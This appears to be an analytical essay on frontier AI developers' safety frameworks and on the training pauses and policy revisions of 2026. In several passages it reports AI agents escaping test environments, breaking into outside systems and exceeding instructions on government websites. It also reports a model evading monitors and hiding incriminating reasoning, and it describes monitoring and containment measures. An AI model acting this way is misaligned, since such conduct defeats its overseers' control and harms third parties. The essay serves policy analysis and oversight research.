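Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, presented the first version of Google DeepMind's framework as a way to prepare for risks beyond those of existing models. It had levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). The second version added deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developer's goals, and included ways to detect and monitor it (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*).

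*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework as an expansion of the areas it covers, which by then included harmful manipulation. Five months earlier, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The two companies reached opposite conclusions about much the same technology, so OpenAI's decision can't have followed only from what the field had learned. It depended partly on how OpenAI had chosen to define severe harm.

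METR's list of the areas covered by the third version of Google DeepMind's framework includes misalignment but no longer has a separate entry for autonomy. Google DeepMind may have kept the same danger under a new name or changed what it tests for.

The current version, 3.1, went further. An analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that Google DeepMind introduced a new type of level, the TCL, and a heightened security standard called Security Level 2+. The company also merged misalignment with machine learning research and added a section on governance. The analysis rates the framework as better overall, but finds that the governance section is thin and that the company still relies too much on its own judgement. This was the only version Google DeepMind released without a press release, although it added a dated notice of the update to its announcement from the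 previous September.

With each version, Google DeepMind has widened the range of dangers it looks for or raised its standards of protection. That does not make it more likely to stop, because a company can add levels without deciding what it will do when a model reaches one without adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) said in February that if a model posed a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety, it would "aim to share information" with governments where this would help the development of safe AI. This is milder than the warning METR wanted from developers in 2023, and it does not commit the company to stopping.

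Google DeepMind's language about other developers is also milder than OpenAI's. The company said that working openly with other companies and governments would help establish common standards for the field.

### Meta, xAI and smaller developers

Meta had the plainest stop condition in METR's December 2025 comparison. Its framework said "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta couldn't reduce the risk, with no exception for rivals. But Meta itself would decide whether both conditions held, and it set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released a model that could do the same damage, Meta might argue that its own was no longer unique. The framework also covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, so the ability to automate AI research would not have triggered the rule.

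METR found that xAI had a condition for halting deployment but none for halting development. The company could therefore decide that a model was too dangerous to release and still use it to build a stronger one. xAI relied on numerical benchmarks more than most other companies did, which could make it easier for outsiders to see when a model had crossed a threshold. However, xAI said only that it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures, which leaves it free not to act on a bad score.

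Of the twelve companies METR compared, six had conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither. METR found no capability thresholds in NVIDIA's framework, so it is unclear how the company would decide when to halt.

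The table below compares the five largest developers. The entries for Meta and xAI describe their frameworks as of December 2025.

| Developer | Does the text require stopping? | Can the company waive it? | Does it mention rivals? | Has the stop condition grown stronger or weaker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Only a delay, in two situations that depend on competitors | It judges whether those situations apply, and its board can change the policy | Yes, throughout | Weaker: it dropped the general promise to pause in February 2026 |
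| OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Yes, at the critical level until it has specified safeguards | Leadership makes the decision and can change the rule; the board can reverse it | Yes, it may lower its safeguards on certain conditions | Mixed: firmer wording and an easier cybersecurity trigger, but fewer triggers overall |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) | Version 3.0 did, by METR's count | It relies largely on its own judgement | It wants common standards for the field | Unclear: more areas and levels, with no sign of a firmer duty to stop |
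| Meta | Yes, if it can't reduce a critical risk | It judges the risk and whether it can reduce it | Perhaps indirectly, through "uniquely enable" | Unclear |
| xAI | For deployment only | Its procedures are ones it "may" use | Unclear | Unclear |

METR's comparison covers Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, which both companies have since replaced. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause two months after the comparison came out, so the number of developers with a general rule to halt development may now be seven instead of eight. METR also recorded only whether each company had a condition, not how easily the company could set it aside. OpenAI's two versions would therefore look the same in the comparison, although a model that could copy itself across the internet would have stopped development under the first and would not, for that reason alone, under the second.

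## When developers slowed or stopped training in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI twice halted some of its most advanced training and Anthropic put off training its next model, mostly without a written rule that required them to. This shows that developers who are free to choose at every stage don't always continue.

### OpenAI's summer slowdown

OpenAI first stopped training in July, before it suspected that Astra might be critical. Immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face, it halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed this work piece by piece and decided what could safely resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's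 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical capability in Astra. The next day, it paused all internal work on the model that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and limited access to networks and tools. Work that met the requirements continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the company's safety framework. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of its plan to delay the release.

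In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) wrote that the slowdown might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. She also asked whether it had come too late, since OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks.

By 18 August, the two-week pause was over, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company was first training and testing at a smaller scale to see how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Many Astra projects were also waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

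OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it quantified only the cost of monitoring. Small detectors now check a model's internal activity continuously and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If total computing power were fixed, that would leave about a sixth less for the work itself.

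### Releasing a critical model

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place. Four days later, it announced that Astra was critical and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release.

This order of events makes it hard to say whether OpenAI kept its 2025 promise to halt development of a critical model until it had specified the safeguards. For more than three weeks, OpenAI treated Astra as possibly critical and stopped only the work that did not meet its new requirements. It had the safeguards by the time it confirmed the classification, so it never halted development completely. Critics could object that OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, because a company can otherwise avoid a halt by delaying the classification. Defenders could reply that OpenAI acted on a suspicion, although its rule applied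 only to a confirmed finding.

Because Astra might have reached the critical threshold, OpenAI imposed its strictest security on all work with the model and monitored it whenever it used tools, even outside training and testing.

For the release, OpenAI required protection against people using Astra to attack well-defended systems and against Astra attacking them without being asked. In tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals, so OpenAI also relied on other safeguards, such as classifiers and stricter limits for accounts it considered risky.

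OpenAI used monitors to read Astra's reasoning and stop actions the model may not have permission to take. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's main argument for releasing Astra anyway was that it behaved better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is reassuring if Astra behaves the same way outside tests. If it behaves worse, OpenAI would depend more on monitors that Astra can sometimes evade.

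OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first raising the alarm. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying customers were to follow within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales to companies defending themselves against cyberattacks as a crucial source of revenue. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to release the same abilities that had made Astra critical.

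### The September pause

On 25 September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, called the pause the company's second in three months. OpenAI said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

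Three days later, OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. This is a better example than the training pause of a developer using its discretion well. OpenAI held back a new model it could have sold because of how the model behaved, without citing a capability threshold.

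At the time, lawmakers and technical experts were pressing OpenAI and other AI companies to slow down, but President Trump had just told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes". AI executives were due at the White House on 29 September. Nobody in the administration seems to have ordered the pause.

On the day it delayed GPT-6.1, OpenAI also said developers should have to produce the safety documentation described earlier before they continue frontier training. Its own condition for restarting was looser, since the company alone would decide when it was confident.

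On 23 October, OpenAI explained in *Securing our frontier model training environment* how it was resuming training. It had built offline environments for training and testing models, then used its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways to escape from isolated virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. OpenAI strengthened its defences as it prepared to resume. The pause therefore probably lasted about four weeks or a little less, and better containment ended it.

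According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wrote on 30 November that it had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. It doesn't seem to have published an estimate of that disadvantage in money, customers or lost time.

### Anthropic's call to slow down

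In September, more than two months before Anthropic delayed any training, its chief executive called for slower AI progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents that behaved as badly but were more capable could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

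Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time about how advanced AI might go wrong. He now considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. The strongest reason *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives for pausing later rather than sooner is that stronger models can make safety research more productive. Outsiders can therefore judge any delay by what the company learned during it.

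The September proposal did not itself slow Anthropic down. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps. Anthropic committed only to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The other two steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries and coordination between governments worldwide. Cheng (2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*) called it rare for competing AI companies to agree on something so critical, but noted that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

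### A later start and a 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin pre-training its next model until January 2027 at the earliest. Pre-training is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic had planned to start in November and that it estimated the delay at six weeks or more. This appears to be the same six-week delay mentioned earlier, which would mean that the delay affects training as well as release.

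Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He described the decision as proactive, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. In this respect, the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than either of OpenAI's training pauses. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had declared that its automated-R&D threshold had been met, but its policy requires a delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors, and Anthropic does not seem to have said that it was in either.

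Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research intended to make future models more capable. Amodei calls the wait experimental and presents it as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

How much the wait slows Anthropic depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which staff can presumably keep using. Suppose the new model would let them work 20% faster. In 14 days with the old model, they would do work that would have taken 11.7 days (14 ÷ 1.2) with the new one, so they would lose 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, they would lose 7 days. The loss is therefore greater when AI is speeding up research more, which is when Amodei thinks a limit is most necessary. But it can never exceed 14 days per model, so a company that trained four such models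 a year would lose at most eight weeks.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, to act on its mission. As with OpenAI, outsiders can't easily check how much the company lost through these decisions. A developer that delayed a training run by six weeks could lose a great deal if a rival used the time to take the lead. It would lose much less if its staff could use the time and computing power for other useful work, or if the rival was also slowing down.

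The table compares the length and cost of each step, and whether a written threshold required it.

| Step | Length | Known cost | Did a written threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, July | Two weeks | Delayed training of models intended for release | No, it followed a security incident |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra work, from 7 August | Weeks for some projects | Delays to research, and about 20% more computing power for monitored work | Partly: the critical cybersecurity threshold called for stronger safeguards |
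| OpenAI's training pause, September | Probably about four weeks | A competitive disadvantage | No, it followed security incidents |
| OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Unclear | Later sales of a new model | Apparently not |
| Anthropic's delay to pre-training, November | At least six weeks | A later start for its next model | Apparently not |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model in capabilities research | 14 days per frontier model | Up to 14 days of faster research each time | Apparently not |

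OpenAI's hold on its largest training run could go in more than one row, because the company attributed its slower scaling to both the July incident and the evidence about Astra.

### Doubts inside the companies

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that these steps were enough. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many of them no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

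OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe. This second point matters for judging the pauses because a developer that only stops releasing models can still be scaling, and a model that can escape its test environment can do harm without reaching a customer.

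The report doesn't show how many employees share these doubts or how strongly they hold them, but opinion is divided. According to Lotz, some people at Anthropic expect humanity to safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, an idea Amodei has rejected.

These doubts are some evidence against the normalisation of deviance, because staff affected by it would have come to see the test results as routine. But managers can overrule doubters, as they did before the Challenger launch. If the companies later release the models, it will matter whether better safeguards persuaded the doubters or managers overruled them. A long delay could make a release more tempting, because the company has spent a great deal on a model it can't yet sell.

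### Restraint or maintenance?

The events of 2026 refute the simplest version of the drift argument, in which a developer that decides afresh at each stage always continues. They also count against the idea that a developer will pause only if it has promised to, since Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February and then delayed its next training run in November. A developer with present bias would typically do the reverse, promising to stop and then finding a reason to continue. Anthropic's behaviour better fits Karnofsky's view that a company might be right to pause on its own but couldn't describe the circumstances in advance.

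His prediction that the rest of the industry would not slow down with Anthropic was less accurate. By the end of November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed training and called for slower progress, but they did so at different times, and neither had promised to stop if the other did.

A defender of the drift argument can reply that all of this was maintenance. A company whose agents have just broken into another company's systems has good commercial reasons to fix its security, even if it intends to scale as fast as it can, because it could face lawsuits, lose customers or provoke new laws. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about six weeks in total, and each ended when the company thought it had repaired its defences. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose when to stop and restart, and both kept the option of building the next model. The only model that either company had classified as critical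 went on sale within a month of the first warning.

The release of Astra is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because OpenAI's framework always allowed the company to release a critical model once the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's agents were later found to have misbehaved on government websites, but they did so in the summer, so this doesn't show that Astra's safeguards failed. The fact that Astra is harder to monitor is a better reason for concern, because it involves the released model itself and OpenAI knew about it before the release.

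On balance, the pauses show that developers will stop for a few weeks when they have an urgent problem they know how to fix. Anthropic's delay and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 suggest that they will sometimes do a little more. None of these cases shows what a developer would do if it could not fix the problem quickly and a rival was pulling ahead, the situation that most worries the first camp.

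An example with invented numbers shows why that case would be so much more informative. Suppose a cautious developer has a 90% chance of pausing for a few weeks after a serious security incident, while a developer that stops only when it would lose little by stopping has a 75% chance. A short pause then multiplies the odds that the developer is cautious by only 1.2. Now suppose that a safeguard is still not ready on the planned restart date and a rival has released a stronger model. If the cautious developer has a 50% chance of staying stopped and the other has a 5% chance, staying stopped multiplies the odds by 10.

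Anthropic may face a mild version of this test in January 2027. If its security or alignment work is behind schedule and it waits longer, even though a competitor has moved ahead, the maintenance explanation will be much harder to believe. If it starts on time with the work unfinished, without having learned anything that makes the work less necessary, the drift argument will look stronger. Starting on time with the work complete would fit both explanations. Outsiders can tell these outcomes apart only if they know before January what Anthropic plans to finish and the evaluators now working inside the company can report whether it did.

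## Were the changes learning or weakening?

When a developer loosens a safety rule, it may have learned that the rule was wrong, or it may no longer be willing to make the sacrifices the rule requires. It would probably give similar reasons in both cases, so outsiders need evidence beyond the new policy itself. Anthropic's changes are the easiest to judge because several people who worked on the policy have argued about them in public.

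### Five tests

These questions help to separate learning from weakening:

- Was the reason unknown when the developer made the rule? A developer can't learn what it already knew.
- Did the change come just before the rule would have bound? Temptation is strongest then, although a rule's faults also tend to show up when staff first have to apply it.
- Do changes run in both directions? Honest learning should sometimes show that a rule was too weak.
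- Would the people who wrote the rule have endorsed this exception beforehand? This comes closest to the definition of dynamic inconsistency, and the best evidence is any exception they wrote down at the time.
- Did people who gained from continuing decide alone? If so, outsiders have less reason to trust their judgement, even if it was correct.

The direction of the changes is weaker evidence than it looks about whether they were learning or weakening. If every revision were equally likely to loosen or tighten a rule, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time. Learning would also steadily loosen a policy that started out too strict. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had thought people would treat later loosening as dishonourable.

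The table gives short answers for three of Anthropic's changes.

| Question | Insider standard, May 2025 | Promise to pause, February 2026 | Automated-R&D threshold, April and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the reason unknown before? | Probably not | Partly | Staff hadn't considered it, but could have |
| Did the change come just before the rule would have bound? | Yes, on a strict reading of the rule | No, but perhaps within two years | Quite possibly, in July |
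| Do changes run in both directions? | Only slightly | No | April's could go either way; July's only made it harder to reach |
| Would the authors have endorsed it? | Plausibly | Their own text suggests not | Unclear |
| Did people who gained decide alone? | No outsider had to agree | No outsider had to agree | No outsider had to agree |

### The insider standard

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before launching the first model that needed the standard. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people were more likely to get unguarded help through a jailbreak than through theft. It cited no new evidence about theft or jailbreaks, and it could have made both arguments earlier. Only seven months before, in October 2024, it had clarified which attackers the standard covered, according to the changelog in its current policy.

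It is harder to say whether the old wording would have delayed the launch. Karnofsky recalls that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required Anthropic to prevent even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the model weights from stealing them, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees, and he believes Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without its new limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The strict reading would probably have forced Anthropic to delay the launch or break its own rule, while under the lenient reading the amendment only wrote down how some staff already understood the standard.

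The authors might well have accepted the exception. The weapons threshold behind the standard concerned people with basic technical training, who are unlikely to have a sophisticated accomplice inside Anthropic. The company also still worries about insiders. For models past the automated-R&D threshold, it plans to search its development records for suspicious behaviour by staff, and it recommends that all developers have controls that even their chief executives would find hard to bypass.

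The change looks like a reasonable correction that Anthropic made because a deadline was close. To be more confident, outsiders would need to know what the company's security tests showed that spring, who proposed the amendment, and whether anyone objected.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping its general promise to pause, and some were newer than others. The best candidate for real learning is the grey zone, the long period when nobody can show that the risk is either low or high. Karnofsky says it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for campaigners to win global action. Anthropic had no reason to doubt that such a line existed until it had spent months, and run a large trial, trying to find out how dangerous its models were.

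The difficulty of the later safeguards was much less surprising. When Karnofsky first promoted these policies, he already thought that no company could protect its model weights from governments if very powerful AI arrived soon. He still thought the goal was worth agreeing on, and hoped that people would "figure something out" if AI came quickly and governments did not regulate it. Anthropic described a similar situation in 2026. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in reply to the post that he had repeatedly told Anthropic staff the security goal was out of reach and that the company would change it before having to meet it. He says they dismissed the warning, and some told him to defer to the company's security chief.

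The timing fits a considered decision better than a last-minute escape. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, so the promise might soon have become hard to keep, but it was not holding up any model.

A different problem with the long preparation is that people relied on the commitment without knowing that Karnofsky, a senior adviser, was working to remove it. Anthropic published version 2.2 in May 2025, three months after he started pushing for the change, and still introduced the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. That description was accurate because the board had not yet approved a change.

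The promise itself only became weaker. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic's exception for an extreme emergency became a broader exception for careless rivals in the second version, and the promise disappeared in the third. In the first version, Anthropic considered when other developers' conduct would justify loosening the rules, and wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own. This is the strongest evidence that it would have rejected the later exception at the time. It might have answered differently if it had known about the politics of 2026, but it did not make its answer depend on politics.

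### Was the race news?

Competition is hard to count as new information, because in the same month that Anthropic made its promise, METR described careful developers slowing down while careless ones rushed ahead. Anthropic did not claim that a particular rival had forced the change. It still says "this situation has not yet arisen" about a world in which one developer pauses and others go ahead without strong safeguards. Anthropic changed the promise because it expected that situation, which it could have expected in 2023.

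Defenders reply that Anthropic could foresee the race but not how governments would respond to it. Karnofsky notes that hopes for strong regulation were near their peak when these policies first appeared. Leading scientists had recently begun to warn of catastrophe, the British government was about to host a summit on AI safety, and a US executive order would soon follow. Someone who projected that progress forward would have expected a very different 2026. Sam Bowman of Anthropic similarly says the company "misjudged what the environment would look like".

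To illustrate this reply with invented numbers, suppose that in 2023 a developer sees a 70% chance that governments will restrain all developers by the time its model becomes dangerous. Pausing is better than continuing by 4 units if governments do this and worse by 6 if they don't. An unconditional promise to pause then has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, so the promise is sensible. When regulation fails to arrive, the developer learns that pausing is now the worse option, so dropping the promise is not dynamically inconsistent.

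But a promise to pause only if governments act would have been worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. A developer that foresaw both outcomes therefore had good reason to include that condition, and METR suggested wording for a similar one only a week after Anthropic made its promise. Anthropic may not have thought this through. It may have been willing to accept the losses from pausing alone, in which case its values later changed. Or it may have wanted the benefits of an unconditional promise without intending to keep it in every case.

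One commenter offered a version of this last explanation for Karnofsky, stressing that it was speculation. The commenter suggested that Karnofsky may never have thought Anthropic should pause alone, but may have wanted the policy to include such a pause because it would push staff to build safeguards. Karnofsky does say that the policies could work as forcing functions without ironclad commitments. If the commenter is right, the case resembles the earlier example of a rule to pause if safeguards are late, which a developer can drop without changing its mind.

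The timing also counts against the reply about regulation. Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were already known by February 2026 and did not prompt the rewrite, which he attributes mainly to faults in the original design. The promise may also have affected what governments did. In an exchange quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argues that Anthropic's commitments strengthened the case for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more open to strict ones. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, replied that the commitments were meant to encourage regulation, since governments would be more likely to write them into law if they worked well at companies.

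Williams and Freund say that safety frameworks did help to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky complains that lawmakers never came close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. Anthropic can fairly say that it did not know in 2023 that lawmakers would fall so far short, but that better explains why it might want a conditional promise than why it made an unconditional one.

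### The automated-R&D threshold

It can be hard to say what counts as learning. In July 2026, for example, staff rewrote the threshold for automated research to exclude cases where overall progress isn't speeding up, using reasoning they could have worked out in February without new evidence.

Working out what a rule means is still a kind of learning. People don't see everything that follows from their beliefs, though decision theorists usually assume they do. For example, "double the rate of progress" is easy to misread. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods normally make AI training nine times as effective in a year. Doubling that rate would make it 81 times as effective, because two years of ninefold growth would happen in one.

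But this kind of learning is easy to abuse, because a company can think harder about a definition just when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic said in April that it was clarifying the threshold and not significantly changing the substance of the policy. By July, it had made the threshold strictly harder to reach.

Karnofsky had a different direction in mind in February. The threshold also determines when Anthropic must arrange an external review, and he wrote that it would ideally be somewhat lower for that purpose. He explained that staff had been short of time and might refine it in a later version. Anthropic partly met his concern by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request reviews below the threshold. The company also concedes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible, but it had not added any by version 3.4.

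The July change may have come just as Anthropic was about to cross the threshold. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by 15 July, even under the new definition. A crossing was at least as likely under April's definition, which had fewer conditions, but neither organisation seems to have published an estimate for it. Without that estimate, we can't tell whether the change postponed the crossing. Anthropic's internal figures from June would show whether staff knew it might.

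Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold. This is evidence against deliberate evasion, but it is weak evidence of how the company would treat a threshold that required it to stop.

### Who made the decisions

Under the current rules, Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy and must consult the Trust, but nobody outside the company has to agree. Staff had some influence over the biggest change. Thomas recalls that people across Anthropic could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and could see near-final drafts for at least three months before its release. Karnofsky collected comments from people who had read previews.

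Many of those people stood to gain financially if Anthropic kept scaling. A commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished that other critics had not mentioned this, since Amodei and, through his marriage, Karnofsky were likely to become billionaires when the company went public. Both men may have argued in good faith, but their sincerity is poor evidence that they were right, because people with money at stake can easily persuade themselves. Outsiders would learn more from a published objection by someone who had a vote and no shares, or from the Trust's advice to the board.

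METR's assessment of the automated-R&D threshold was a partial check, but METR was judging the company against a definition that the company had chosen.

### What had Anthropic promised?

Habryka objects mainly to how Anthropic's staff described the old policy, and less to the new one. He had been asking them about what he saw as an earlier promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. He says that in almost every conversation they told him the RSP, by contrast, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to its thresholds. None of them said that the commitment depended on what other companies did.

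In one written exchange of this kind, a critic complained that the first RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the policy's commitment to pause, and called such complaints lazy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had only been describing where the lines were, and had not said Anthropic would never move them. He added that his case for such policies had always depended on governments turning them into law.

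Habryka responded with a comparison. Suppose he assured a worried user that LessWrong had committed never to share private messages, then a week later used a clause allowing changes to the privacy policy to share the messages. The user would feel deceived, even though the clause had been there all along.

Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and says Anthropic is responsible for that impression. But the company could always revise the policy, and METR's original proposal included an escape clause. He expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. He has also seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important decisions because of those promises. But he joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025, so he was not well placed to hear what staff were telling people in 2023.

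Thomas, who was there earlier, largely supports Habryka's account, although he thinks critics have taken Hubinger's remarks out of context. He says that in 2023 and 2024 many employees, including him, presented the commitments as much more ironclad than made sense, and that this showed poor judgement. His admission and the written exchange are strong evidence that some staff described the policy as binding. There is less public evidence about how many people took jobs, invested or held back criticism as a result.

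Anthropic's right to revise the policy does not settle the dispute. Another critic argued that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the link between dangerous capabilities and a pause. The 2024 changes mostly fit that expectation, but the 2026 change does not, because it removed what many supporters considered the main point of the policy.

Mowshowitz treats the rewrite as a matter of trust. He is glad that Anthropic announced it in advance instead of quietly breaking its promise just before a release. But he thinks a company should face consequences for breaking a promise, even when breaking it is the right decision. Habryka similarly thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he calls unworkable, but still wants to hold the company accountable.

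Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that the prospect of public anger was what enforced the commitments. A developer that expects to argue well has little reason to fear breaking its word if outsiders forgive every well-argued revision. But if they never forgive one, developers will keep bad rules or make no promises. A sensible outsider could accept the new policy and still trust the next promise less. Mowshowitz does this when he says that Anthropic should now call its plans intentions rather than commitments.

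### How outsiders judged the revisions

Williams and Freund at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, wrote the most detailed independent assessment of the rewrite. They first reacted rather negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because reporting high risk would alarm people less than pausing. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They thought that keeping the promise and relying on the escape clause would have encouraged the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

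They also say that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The policies could lead to the same safeguards when Anthropic knows exactly what its rivals are doing. When it doesn't, the new policy favours continuing, whereas the old one favoured caution.

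Williams and Freund think that Anthropic could have kept more promises that did not depend on anyone else. It could have set a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. Neither step would have put Anthropic far behind its competitors, so competition does not explain why it left them out. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic did less than its own reasoning implied it should.

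Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports and safety plans, but he saw the rewrite as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

Forecasters had also lost faith in Anthropic's old promise. Hubinger had once predicted a substantial chance that the company's commitments would force it to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. Mowshowitz reported that the market probability was about zero by April 2026. He promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Its six-week delay in November is the closest it has come to such a pause.

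## What could make a scaling commitment hold

Anthropic's board could end the company's general promise to pause without outside consent. How far people can rely on such a promise depends on who can undo it, how fast, and what they would lose by doing so. A rule that nobody can undo will do a lot of damage if it turns out to be wrong, so the firmest promise isn't always the best one. Economists have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly in work on inflation and government debt.

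### Rules that bend

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models a government that appoints a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does. Left alone, the banker would keep inflation low but do too little to protect jobs in a severe shock. The government can overrule the banker, but it then suffers a fixed penalty, such as a political row. The best penalty is above zero but finite. In ordinary times, it deters the government from overruling the banker. In a crisis, the government would accept the penalty, and the banker, foreseeing this, gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. In the model, this arrangement works better than either a rigid rule or a government that decides everything for itself.

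A rule that makes a developer pause at a capability threshold could bend in a similar way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pausing is right at 80% of thresholds. At these, continuing would benefit the developer's executives by 2 but cause an overall loss of 5. At the other 20%, something nobody foresaw makes pausing a serious mistake, and continuing would bring a gain of 30 to the executives and everyone else. The table counts pausing as 0.

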